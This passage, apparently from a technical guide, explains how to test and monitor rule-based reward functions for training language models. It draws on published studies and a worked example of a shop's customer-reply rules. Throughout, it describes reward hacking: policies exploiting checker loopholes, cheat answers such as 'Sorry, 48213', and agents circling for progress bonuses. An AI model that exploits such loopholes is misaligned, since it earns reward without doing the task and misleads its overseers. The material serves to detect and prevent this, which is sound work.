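They summarise the result as a fall in false rejections from 58–92% to at most 5%, although Mistral's suites started at 95%. This reduction required discarding between 61% and 95% of the suites. If each suite belonged to one training prompt, the team would lose those prompts too, and the remaining prompts would probably be the easier ones.

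This gate does not catch rules that are too generous, so a function that gives every answer full marks would pass. Only eight of Mistral's 164 suites passed, and two of those accepted every program.

The low rejection rates also somewhat overstate the quality of the surviving suites. Two Qwen models wrote the programs in the table, so the suites written by Qwen were checking code in the style of their own model family. When Chen and colleagues used correct programs from three other model families, the rejection rate for one set of surviving Qwen suites rose from 1.0% to 6.4%.

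### Correcting the expected results

Most of the discarded suites had failed because of wrong expected results, so the team runs the known-correct program on each test's input and copies its output into the test as the expected result. For example, if a test's expected result is 7 and the correct program returns 8, the team changes the 7 to 8.

For one set of test suites written by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the repair raised the share that passed the gate from 21% to 69%, or 3.3 times as many. The ratio was higher for weaker models, at 4.7 and 6.9 for two Llama models and 10.6 for Mistral. Chen and colleagues deleted no tests, and they measured the results on programs that the repair had not used. The repaired suites rejected 4% to 6% of correct programs, rising to 8% to 16% for programs from other model families, and still caught at least 94% of the wrong ones.

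The models had therefore chosen useful inputs but miscalculated the expected results. *Coding Triangle* (2025) reports similar evidence. Models' programs passed the models' own tests more often than the real tests. The difference was up to 40 percentage points when the model had also written the expected results, but at most 5 points when a correct program supplied them.

Some suites still failed after the repair because they required an error message that the task did not specify. Correcting a value cannot fix such a test, so somebody has to delete it.

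Both the gate and the repair need a correct answer that the team can trust. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that on a real task, finding one may be the problem the team is trying to solve. If the trusted answer is wrong, the gate will discard good suites and the repair will copy the mistake into the tests. The shop has no trouble finding correct answers, since its staff have been answering customers for years. A pipeline like Weng and colleagues', which drafts checkers for 12,000 prompts without reference answers, can't use either method as it stands.

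### Good answers that look different

A rule that accepts only an exact copy of one correct answer would pass the first step. Yin and colleagues therefore collected 1,344 more valid solutions to the 222 tasks in their benchmark of checkers written by AI agents. Of these, 840 differed from the reference solution only in presentation, and the other 504 used a different implementation or route.

To choose what to vary in a test, the tester takes each condition in the rules, finds the requirement that justifies it, and changes something that the requirement leaves open. For example, Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a checker that treated an omitted optional setting as empty, although the task documented a default value. The checker passed the model's own tests because every correct answer in them included the setting. An answer that omitted it would have exposed the mistake. Yin and colleagues recommend this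 method but did not measure how well it works.

Real answers are also useful because they vary in ways nobody planned. The shop could take 50 good replies at random from its staff's past emails and add some from the untrained policy, whose style may differ. If the rules accept all 50 staff replies, they could still wrongly reject nearly 6% of such replies, at the 95% confidence level.

### Near-misses and cheats

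A near-miss is a good answer with one thing wrong. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, made near-misses by editing correct runs on two benchmarks whose checkers also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. The benchmarks are AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena, where it fills in forms and orders items on a workplace website.

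The checkers did well when the edit left work out or changed a requested value. AppWorld's checkers rejected all 168 such runs. WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value.

The checkers sometimes missed extra work, however. In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to colleagues who haven't paid for a dinner. The checker matched each request to its recipient but didn't count the requests, so it accepted a run in which the agent asked one colleague twice. Repeating the last step caused an extra change in 15 of 48 tasks, and the checkers missed it in six of those. With one count check added for each of the two affected types of task, the checkers caught all six and still accepted every correct run.

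WorkArena's checker accepted all 36 runs in which the agent had filled in an unrequested field. The web page set a warning flag when an unexpected field changed, but submitting the form loaded a new page, which erased the flag. When the checker ran after every field, it caught some of these changes. A team should therefore test its rules through the same code that will call them during training, because a correctly written rule can still fail when that code runs it.

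Abrich designed the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the results reveal particular holes but not how common they are. The edits also needed checking, because repeating the last step had no detectable effect in 33 AppWorld runs, and accepting those runs may have been correct.

Another of Abrich's tests, which requires no editing, scores a correct run for one task with the checker for a similar task. The checkers rejected the run in all 118 cases. The shop can run the same test by scoring a good reply to one customer against another customer's order number.

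Cheats are answers written to get the reward without doing the work. Yin and colleagues included 798 such attacks, such as faked signs of success. For text rules, the simplest test is to look for the shortest answer that earns full marks.

### Ten replies for the shop

The shop can put these tests in a small table. The customer's order number is 48213, and the scores come from the reward function drafted earlier.

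| Kind of test | Reply | Should earn | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known correct | "We're sorry that order 48213 is late. We are tracing it." | 1 | 1 |
| Valid variation | "We regret the delay to order 48213. We are tracing it." | 1 | 0.5 |
| Valid variation | "Sorry that order 48213, due on Monday, is late." | 1 | 0 |
| Valid variation | "Sorry that order 48213, sent in 2 separate parcels, is late." | 1 | 0 |
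| Valid variation | "Sorry that order `_48213_` is late." | 1 | 0.5 |
| Near-miss | "Sorry that order 48213 is late. It will arrive on 12 May." | 0 | 0 |
| Near-miss | "Sorry that order 48213 is late. It will arrive by the weekend." | 0 | 1 |
| Near-miss | "Sorry that order 48231 is late." | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Near-miss | "Sorry that order 48213 is late. We have refunded you." (No refund exists.) | 0 | 1 |
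| Cheat | "Sorry, 48213" | Less than 1 | 1 |

Only three of the ten replies get the right score. Some of the faults were already apparent from the code, but two are easy to miss and take a minute to fix. The date rule treats any word that starts with "sep" as September, so it reads "2 separate" as a date. The order-number rule fails when the policy puts the number in italics with underscores, because Python counts an underscore as part of a word.

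Better patterns won't catch the invented refund. The tester can give "Sorry, 48213" a lower score only after realising that the shop also wants useful replies.

### A loose version and a strict version

Scoring every reply by hand is slow. To save testers' time, a team can write a loose and a strict version of a rule and run both on a large set of unlabelled replies. Someone then needs to read only the replies on which the two versions disagree, and decide what the requirement means in those cases.

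The shop's loose version might ban a date only in a sentence that contains "arrive" or "deliver". The strict version might ban every date, along with "weekend" and "soon". If the two versions gave different results on 30 of 500 replies from the untrained policy, a person would read those 30.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used this comparison with fuzzing, which means generating large numbers of awkward inputs automatically. Ray wrote faulty checkers for three kinds of task:

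- Maths checkers that took the first number anywhere in the answer, ignored contradictory final answers or allowed too much rounding.
- Checkers for tool calls, which are structured requests to another program, that looked only for the required fields and ignored wrong values, extra fields or duplicates.
- Code checkers that ran only the tests visible to the programmer, accepted printed text as proof of success or had no time limit.

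Ray then added the missing checks one at a time and counted the wrong answers that still passed.

| Task | Wrong answers tested | Accepted at first | Accepted after each added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 120 | 100 | Final answer must be marked: 28. No contradictions: 28. Tight rounding: 0 |
| Tool calls | 500 | 437 | Right tool: 374. Right values: 187. No extra fields: 124. No duplicates: 62. Nothing around the request: 0 |
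| Code | 100 | 55 | Returned value must match: 26. Hidden tests: 0. Function name: 0. Time limit: 0 |

Testing the rules before training shows a team where to focus its effort. In maths, marking the final answer removed 72 of the 100 false acceptances, and the check for contradictions removed none. The contradiction check may still be useful, since the marking rule may already have removed the false acceptances it would have caught.

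Ray planted the bugs, wrote the strict versions and generated the wrong answers, so the fall to zero was almost guaranteed. The sets for tool calls and code also contained no correct answers, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored just as well on them.

To test whether the bugs could be exploited, Ray ran two simple search programs that picked from a fixed list of answer templates and favoured those with high rewards. With the faulty maths checker, one program reached an average reward of 0.97, but only 15% of its answers were correct by the strict standard. Ray did not train a language model, so it is unclear how quickly one would find the same bugs during training.

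In a smaller test of existing software, the tool math-verify accepted 10 of the 60 maths answers that Ray counted as wrong, while a stricter checker accepted none. Those ten answers mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer, so whether they are wrong depends on what the team wants. The stricter checker also accepted all 40 correct answers in this small set. It may well reject correct answers elsewhere, because it failed to read 24 of the 100 answers, compared with 10 for math-verify.

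Ray also tried jsonschema, a common tool for checking data formats, on 80 wrong tool calls. It accepted none, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A team should count unreadable answers separately from rejected ones, or it may mistake a broken parser for a strict rule.

### Changing one check at a time

The tests themselves may have gaps, which mutation testing can reveal. The tester deliberately changes or removes one check in the rules, reruns all the tests and sees whether any score changes. If none does, the tests would also have missed a real mistake in that check.

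Here are four such changes to the shop's rules, applied to the ten replies:

| Change to the rules | Replies whose score changes |
|---|---|
| Remove the ban on dates | 3 |
| Always give the half point for the order number | 2 |
| Remove the word limit | 0 |
| Accept only "sorry" as an apology | 0 |

All ten replies are short, and none contains "apologise" or "apologies", so the shop needs more tests. A reply of 119 words and one of 120 would test the limit and reveal the common mistake of writing "at most 120" for "under 120".

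One check can hide the effect of another. If a reply is too long and also promises a date, removing the rule against promising dates doesn't change the reward, because the word limit still sets it to zero. So it is best for each near-miss to break only one rule.

A changed score also doesn't prove that the original rule was right. For example, removing the date ban raises the score of the reply about "2 separate parcels" to the full mark it deserves. Mutation testing shows only that the tests depend on a check, so someone still has to compare the scores with the requirements.

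### Verifier4Verifier

Yin and colleagues combined mutation testing with five other checks in an audit called Verifier4Verifier. They used it to examine the existing checkers for 267 benchmark tasks, together with the test answers they had written themselves.

| Check | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the checker on every test answer and investigates any unexpected verdict |
| Repeatability | Runs it again from the same starting state and confirms that the verdict is the same |
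| Provenance | Records which test answer and which version of the checker produced each verdict |
| Consistent labels | Looks for answers that give the checker identical information but should get opposite verdicts |
| Trivial checkers | Confirms that the tests expose a checker that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution |
| Mutation | Changes one check and confirms that at least one verdict changes |

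The check for consistent labels can show that a rule is impossible to write. For instance, it would flag the shop's ban on untrue statements if the rules' only inputs were the reply and the order number.

The audit found confirmed defects in 45 of the 267 tasks, or 17%. Of these, 35 came from a single bug in the program that read the test results, which counted skipped tests as passes. Five tasks had answer keys that contradicted their own instructions. In three software tasks, the checker misread the test output and gave full credit when it found no results, so a change that did nothing could pass. In another task, the checker treated a browser's failure to start as evidence that a web page was safe. In the last, the checker gave different verdicts on the same answer.

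Without the shared bug, the rate would be 10 in 232, or about 4%. Researchers had already published these benchmarks and used them to compare models, so a newly drafted set of rules is unlikely to have fewer errors. It is also worth testing common code first, since one mistake there, like the shared bug, can spoil dozens of tasks.

The remaining 222 tasks passed all six checks. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 changes to their checkers, and every change altered at least one verdict. But they caution that agreement between a checker and its tests doesn't prove either of them right. Mutation testing can't reveal a missing check, because it only alters checks that exist. AppWorld's checkers didn't count payment requests, so mutating them would not have revealed the duplicates that Abrich found.

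### When the drafter tests its own rules

The drafter can write hundreds of tests in a minute, but they will probably miss the same cases as the rule. If the drafter lists only three words for an apology in the rule, it will probably test the rule with replies that contain those three words. The rule then passes every test, even though "we regret" is missing from both the rule and the tests.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect in ordinary programming. They collected faulty programs written by five language models and, for each task, chose the fault that was hardest to detect. They then asked the model that had written each program for tests, either in the conversation that contained the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program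 failed it and a correct program passed.

Tests written in the new conversation detected 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty program detected about 14%. All five models showed this difference. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't remove it, and neither did writing more tests. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and checked its own work, but they detected fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone.

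This is probably because the model takes the program's behaviour as a guide to what the program should do. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example of a model that treated a bug as intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it. When a model writes tests from faulty code, the amount of code the tests run is also a poor predictor of whether they will find the fault.

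Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, studied a milder problem, in which a model built correct programs but wrote incomplete tests for them. They planted 46 faults in three small online services the model had built. A copy of the model that started with a fresh context detected more of the faults than the original model's tests did. It also pointed out ambiguities in the specification, though it occasionally expected the wrong result. A model from another company detected no more faults than the fresh copy.

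So the practical advice is to open a new conversation and give the model the requirements but not the rules. Paying for a second company's model seems less important, although three services are too few to settle this. When a test and a rule conflict, a person should check the requirement to see which is wrong.

A new conversation helps only with mistakes that come from having seen the rules. If the shop writes "no delivery date" and means that replies must not promise one, both the drafter and the tester may still read it as a ban on mentioning any date.

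### Requirements that nobody listed

In the last step, someone who hasn't seen the rules lists what a good answer must do. The shop could ask an experienced employee how to reply to a customer whose parcel is late. The list would probably include telling the customer what happens next, which none of the five wishes covers and "Sorry, 48213" fails to do. If the employee read the rules first, they would end up reviewing those rules again instead of writing an independent list.

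Two people can still forget the same requirement, and then no test will reveal it. Each test pairs an answer with the score that somebody thinks it should get. If nobody has thought of a requirement, an answer that breaks it looks correct and the test passes. Sion and April use the term "requirement gap" for the difference between what people need and what they have written down. Their framework leaves this gap to human approval because testing against a written specification cannot close it.

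Abrich's repair of AppWorld gives a small example. One task was to add songs to a queue, and the new test checked that the queue grew by the right number of songs. Abrich then tried the repaired tests on older runs by AI agents. In one of them, the agent had added the right songs but had also started playing music, which nobody had requested. The repaired tests accepted that run, as the original ones had, because the repair covered only the kind of extra change that Abrich had thought of.

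People often recognise a bad answer that they would not have thought to forbid, so it helps to sample a few hundred answers from the untrained policy and read the highest-scoring ones. If one of them promises the customer a free gift, the shop has found a missing requirement and can add the reply to the test table.

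## Monitoring a run and revising the rules

Even well-tested rules can fail once the policy writes answers that nobody tested, and the reward may keep rising after the rules fail. A team therefore needs measurements other than the reward during the run, and should decide beforehand which results would make it stop the run.

### What to record

If the shop's average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.75, the policy may have learned to quote order numbers, or it may just have stopped mentioning dates. The average is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the pass rate of each rule, which the code has already computed.

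Some reward formulas make the total reward useless for monitoring. *PersonalPlan* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to plan programming lessons for a team of AI tutors. Three rule-based scores measure whether the plan can run, how many keywords from the learner's profile it contains, and how many of four teaching phases it covers. The method subtracts the group's mean from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and then adds the three results. Apart from a separate penalty for plans that can't run, the total therefore averages zero in every group, however good the policy is. Only the raw scores can show progress, so the method keeps a running average of each and gives more weight to any score that lags behind its target.

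The share of groups with identical rewards shows how much of the run is wasted. In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to answer questions by searching the web. With the basic reward alone, between 40.7% and 48.0% of groups had identical rewards. For the 8-billion-parameter model, every answer was right in 23.5% of groups and wrong in 14.3%, and in the remaining identical-reward groups every answer got the same partial score. These cases are worth counting separately because groups where every answer fails suggest a broken check or prompts that are too hard, while groups where every answer passes suggest easy prompts or a trick that always earns the reward.

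Length and repetition are also easy to measure. In the two legal experiments, responses grew until they hit the token limit and citations per answer roughly quadrupled. A chart would have shown either change. A team can record the median length, the share of answers that reach the limit, and how many answers in a batch open with the same sentence. For agents that use tools, it can count identical calls in a row. High values don't prove that something is wrong, since good apologies resemble each other, but a sudden change is a reason to read some answers.

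Crashes and timeouts in reward functions need to be counted separately from low scores. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library that stops with an error when a reward function fails, rather than scoring the answer zero and continuing the run on a meaningless reward.

### An audit score outside the reward

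An audit score measures real quality on a small random sample of answers and never enters the reward. At the shop, an employee could look up each sampled order and decide whether they would send the reply. These invented figures show what a failing run might look like:

| Step | Average reward | Replies staff would send | Gap | Median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 85 |
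| 50 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 78 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 60 |
| 150 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 31 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 9 |

The growth of the gap matters more than its size, because the two scores measure different things. Up to step 100 the gap widens slowly while both scores improve, so training is still worthwhile. By step 150 the reward has risen 8 points and the audit score has fallen 10. The policy is moving toward replies as short as "Sorry, 48213", which rarely trigger the date rule. The shop should stop training and go back to the model it saved at step 100.

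Lyngkhoi and colleagues recommend reserving the judge for evaluation, because calling it for every rollout adds a lot of delay for a small gain. AgentTune also lets users put a judge in the reward. One of AgentTune's retraining triggers fires when the average reward drifts below its earlier level. This would catch a policy that is getting worse at its task, but it would miss one that is exploiting the rules, because exploiting them raises the reward.

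Wen and colleagues also kept judges out of the reward and used them only to evaluate finished models. The larger PersonalPlan model got the highest judged score for fitting the learner's profile, 0.76, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. But when judges compared whole tutoring sessions, they preferred those planned by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A model can therefore do better on an evaluation that resembles its reward than on a broader one. The pedagogy score overlaps with the reward even more directly because both count the same four teaching phases. Wen and colleagues leave it to future work to check the judged scores against human raters.

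### How many answers to audit

Suppose the share of good replies falls from p₁ to p₂ between two checkpoints (saved versions of the model). To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about this many replies from each checkpoint:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Drop in good replies | Replies to audit at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
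| 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 60% | 79 |

With 50 replies per checkpoint, the shop would detect a ten-point drop about one time in five. At a minute per reply, 290 replies take nearly five hours. The shop can reduce the work by using the same customer messages at both checkpoints. If 15% of the replies go from good to bad and 5% go from bad to good, about 155 messages are enough.

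A judge could audit 290 replies for about 26 cents at the lowest price given earlier, but its mistakes would make a drop look smaller. If it accepts 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones, a ten-point drop looks like seven points, and detecting it takes about 635 replies, which would still cost less than 60 cents. The greater danger is that the judge also accepts the bad replies the policy has learned to produce, as happened with the fake refusals, so a person should read some of the same replies.

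A random sample is right for measuring quality but inefficient for finding new loopholes. The team should look for loopholes by reading a few dozen replies that received full marks, and should exclude these replies from the audit score.

### When the audit becomes a target

An audit score is no longer independent once the team uses it to choose between rules. If ten sets of rules all produce policies with 70% good replies, and the team audits 290 replies from each, the best will score about 74% by luck alone. The team could detect this error by auditing a fresh sample of replies from the winning policy.

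Fresh samples don't correct a consistent bias in the auditor. If the auditor scores long replies too highly, then each time the team keeps the rules with the highest audit score, it favours rules that produce long replies, even though the auditor never supplied a reward. Repeated selection exploits the bias as training on the auditor's scores would, only more slowly. It is therefore sensible to reserve a second set of prompts, and preferably a different auditor, for the final decision, and to use them as rarely as possible.

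### Eureka and rewriting rewards from results

*Eureka* (2023) introduced the use of a language model to rewrite reward code in response to training results. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an evolutionary search. The language model proposes several reward functions, and the system trains a robot policy on each, keeps the best function, and gives the model statistics on how each part of the reward behaved. The model then writes a new batch based on the best function, and the cycle repeats.

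Each reward function stays fixed while a policy trains on it. Training is the expensive part because each candidate function needs its own run. Eureka could test hundreds of candidates in fast parallel simulations. A team training a language model can rarely afford that many runs, so it has to learn more from each one.

### Short trial runs and targeted repairs

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats reward design as debugging. Its main tests used small grid worlds in which an agent gets a reward only for finishing the task. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which it almost never does by exploring randomly. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote reward functions that added bonuses for partial progress.

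The researchers found two common faults in the first drafts. One was a repeated bonus for partial progress, which they call reward flooding. For example, one function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and finished only about 5% of the time. The other was misreading the interface, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for actions or using undocumented data fields. A less common fault was making bonuses too small to matter.

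To catch such faults, each draft went through a probe, a trial run of 500 episodes. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning about reward hacking. If both were below 0.1, a warning noted that the bonuses might be too weak. Haiku then received its code, the measurements and any warnings, and wrote a new version. After at most three rounds, a new agent trained for 3,000 episodes on the final version.

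In one DoorKey run, the first draft of the rules gave a reward of 0.25 once for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The probe of this draft succeeded 29% of the time. Later versions removed the repeated bonus, and their probes succeeded 67% and then 78% of the time. The final agent succeeded 99% of the time.

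The table shows average success rates over ten runs:

| Task | No added bonuses | First draft | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped most on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where the agent must complete clear steps in order. On LavaGap and FourRooms, even the revised bonuses led to worse results than using no bonuses.

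### How much the revisions deserve credit

Longer training doesn't explain the DoorKey result. Agents trained without bonuses reached only 4.7%, even with as many episodes as the whole revision process used. Wang and colleagues then varied what Haiku received when it revised its code.

| Information given for the revision | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
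| Measurements and a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Measurements, the list and warnings about this run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list accounts for much of the gain, and a team could put such a list in the first prompt without a trial run. The additional gains from the warnings could be due to chance.

In a stricter test, the drafter had a full description of the interface and the same advice from the start. Each pair of runs began with the same first draft, and only one run revised it. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six differences between revised and unrevised runs was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On KeyCorridor, revision raised Claude Opus 5's average from 84.2% to 99.9% but lowered Haiku's from 52.1% to 46.5%. On DoorKey, DeepSeek V4 Pro's first drafts already reached 99.5%, which left almost no room for improvement.

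Picking the best of three independent drafts worked about as well as revising one. It gave success rates of 92.3% on DoorKey and 60.1% on KeyCorridor, neither significantly different from the results of the original revision process. This makes sense for DoorKey, where the choice of draft mattered far more than chance in training. The standard deviation of success rates there was 47.5 points across ten drafts, but only 0.3 points across ten random seeds with the same draft.

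The warnings could also do harm. In a small test with three runs per setting, removing the reward-hacking warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Low success early in a probe can just mean that the agent is still learning. On the same task, probes of 800 episodes gave 100% success and probes of 500 episodes gave 40%, again with only three runs each.

The method failed on tasks where a simulated body has to run or hop. These tasks have no yes-or-no measure of success, so the software always recorded success as zero. Because rewards were around 2,000 while recorded success was zero, every probe set off the hacking warning, and the drafter responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On Hopper, the final score was 525, compared with 882 for the simulator's ordinary reward after the same total training. Replacing the warning with a check on whether rewards were rising or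 falling stopped the false alarms but brought no reliable improvement. The log should therefore record a missing audit score as missing, not as zero.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

There is a way to add guidance without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for what they called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state looks. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

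F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. If γ is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel when the extra rewards are added up:

total extra reward = Φ(end) − Φ(start)

If every ending has a potential of zero, the extra reward adds up to the same total on every route, so it can't make a worse route look better. The same cancellation works for discounted totals when γ is below 1.

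Suppose states in which the agent holds the key have a potential of 0.2 and all other states have a potential of zero. Picking up the key adds 0.2 to the agent's reward and dropping it subtracts 0.2, so repeating the two gains nothing. An agent that holds the key until time runs out loses the 0.2 at the end. With an ordinary one-time bonus, it would keep the 0.2 even if it never opened the door.

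The bonuses that language models draft usually lack this guarantee because they reward progress and never subtract that reward later. Wang and colleagues point out that their generated functions also leave out the discount factor and may add penalties for standing still. A one-time bonus can't accumulate, but it can still change which behaviour scores best.

Even with the right form, the guarantee preserves whichever behaviour scores highest under the original reward, including any that does so because of an error in that reward. It also applies only to the best possible policy, and a short run may end far from that. Shaping offers little for single written answers because, with γ at 1, it adds the same total to every answer to a prompt, and group-relative learning subtracts that total again. The shop's half point for an apology is part of the goal, so it has to change which reply scores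 best, which shaping can't do. Shaping is more useful for agents whose training assigns credit to individual steps.

### Switching rewards during a run

A reward that suits a policy early in training may no longer suit it once it becomes competent. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng et al., 2026) therefore compares a few candidate rewards at several points in a run. At each point, it copies the policy with its full training state, trains one copy briefly on each reward, and scores all the copies on the same external measure. Early comparisons were unreliable because a weak robot policy rarely reached the situations in which the rewards differed, but later comparisons consistently favored the same reward.

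The main test was FrankaCabinet, a simulated robot-arm task. Over eight runs, training on the final reward from the start reached an average peak score of 0.215 and ended at 0.022. Starting with an easier reward and then switching to the final one reached 0.389 and ended at 0.163. Delaying the switch lowered the final score to 0.089. Smoothing the switch with potential-based shaping produced a final score of 0.036, despite the method's mathematical guarantee. That version took its potentials from the policy's earlier value estimates, which may have been out of date.

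With four checkpoints, three rewards and 20 steps per copy, the comparisons would add 240 training steps to the shop's run of 200. When Wu and colleagues gave ordinary training a similar amount of extra training, its peak score rose to 0.339, but its final score stayed at 0.019. Extra training can thus account for about 70% of the difference in peak score.

Simple methods that kept changing the reward in response to recent scores peaked between 0.051 and 0.113, worse than never switching. This is a good argument against adjusting the rules every time scores change. Wu and colleagues chose their schedules on one set of random seeds and tested them on another, which is the right precaution against fitting a schedule to the audit. The best schedule still depended on the candidate rewards.

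### Looking at behaviour between runs

Statistics can show that a reward failed without showing what the policy did. Lee and colleagues therefore built the Reward Design Agent, which combines a search like Eureka's with a model that watches videos. It splits an instruction into subtasks, scores each one in a sample of recorded episodes, and describes what went wrong. GPT-5 uses the descriptions to revise the subtasks and the reward code before the next round of training.

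In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk to a package and push it to a target with both hands. It learned to get the package there by pushing with its torso instead. The revised code multiplied the reward for forward movement by the weaker of the two hands' contact with the package, so the robot earned nothing for movement unless it used both hands.

| Tasks | Follows the instruction: Eureka | Follows the instruction: new system | Reaches the goal: Eureka | Reaches the goal: new system |
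|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

On the humanoid tasks, the new system's robots followed instructions better than Eureka's but reached the goal less often. Eureka's robots sometimes threw the package to its target. GPT-4.1 rated how well the robots followed instructions. The comparison favours the new system because its search used similar ratings from GPT-5 to choose between rewards, while Eureka's search didn't optimise for them.

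The videos still seem to matter, since adding video analysis raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82 on two representative tasks. A team training a language model could similarly have a model read a sample of answers after each run and describe their faults. This would take less compute than judging every rollout, but the search still needs a training run for each candidate. With eight candidates in each of five rounds, a humanoid task took 40 runs per seed.

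### Adding criteria while the policy trains

ARBOR changes the reward throughout a run. A language model compares successful and unsuccessful searches for the same question and drafts criteria for good searching. The system keeps a draft only if its scores differ among searches for the same question and correlate with the quality of the final answers. It merges similar drafts into general criteria, such as stopping once the evidence is sufficient, and drops any that no longer distinguish good searches from bad ones. At each step, a live judge applies two criteria by comparing pairs of searches, and the resulting scores add a small amount to the ordinary reward.

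The share of groups with identical rewards fell from 40.7–48.0% to 23.4–32.5%, and it fell most where every answer had been wrong. Average accuracy was 2.0 to 4.2 points higher than with the ordinary reward. The same model served as judge in training and evaluation, but the trend was the same with a different evaluator. Fewer identical rewards don't guarantee better learning, because random inconsistency in a judge's scoring also makes rewards differ, so the gains in accuracy are better evidence.

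ARBOR loses most of the advantages of frozen rules. The number of judge calls grows with the number of rollouts, and the same answer can get different scores at different steps. Its retirement rule would also be risky for hard limits. Once every reply is under 120 words, the shop's word limit no longer affects learning, but if the limit were retired, the replies could grow long again.

### What each revision costs

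| Method | When the reward changes | Work for a model after the first draft | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Between runs | Rewrites code from statistics | One run per candidate |
| Wang and colleagues | After short probes | Rewrites code from measurements and warnings | Up to three probes |
| Reward Design Agent | Between runs | Watches sample episodes and rewrites code | One run per candidate |
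| RHyVE | During a run, from a fixed set | None | A short run per reward at each checkpoint |
| ARBOR | Throughout a run | Writes criteria and judges rollouts | None |

After any revision, new rewards can't be compared directly with old ones. An average of 0.8 under stricter rules may mean better answers than 0.9 under the old ones. Because the rules are frozen code, the team can easily run both versions on the same stored answers to compare them. The audit should stay the same across versions so that its results can be compared. Changing several rules at once can save a training run but makes it harder to tell which change helped.

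Once the new rules score a trick at zero, going back to a checkpoint from before the trick spread is usually better than trying to train it away. If nearly all of the policy's answers use the trick, many groups will contain no rewarded answer to learn from.

### When to stop, revise or restore a judge

The limits in this table are a reasonable starting point, not the result of an experiment. A team should set its own before it sees any results.

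| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The reward and the audit score both rise | Continue |
| The reward rises but the audit score stays flat for two audits | Read 50 answers with full marks, and stop if many share a trick |
| The audit score falls ten points below its best | Audit new samples from both checkpoints, and stop if they confirm the drop |
| The fault has an exact description that code can check | Revise the rule, repeat the tests and resume from the best checkpoint |
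| The fault requires understanding the answer, or two revisions have each led to a new loophole | Restore a judge for that requirement |

The new samples are necessary because the best score so far is probably partly due to luck, so a later score will often look like a decline even if performance hasn't dropped. The limit of two revisions keeps the team from patching one loophole after another and gradually tuning the rules to the audit.

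A restored judge can score only some of the outputs. PAJAMA passes only its uncertain cases to a model, and the correction method by Moya and colleagues uses audits of a sample of accepted answers. The shop could add a minimum length to rule out "Sorry, 48213", but the policy might then pad its replies with empty phrases. A judge is better suited to checking whether a reply tells the customer what will happen next. It can skip replies that break the word limit or promise a date, since those score zero anyway. Even judging every reply would cost the shop very little.
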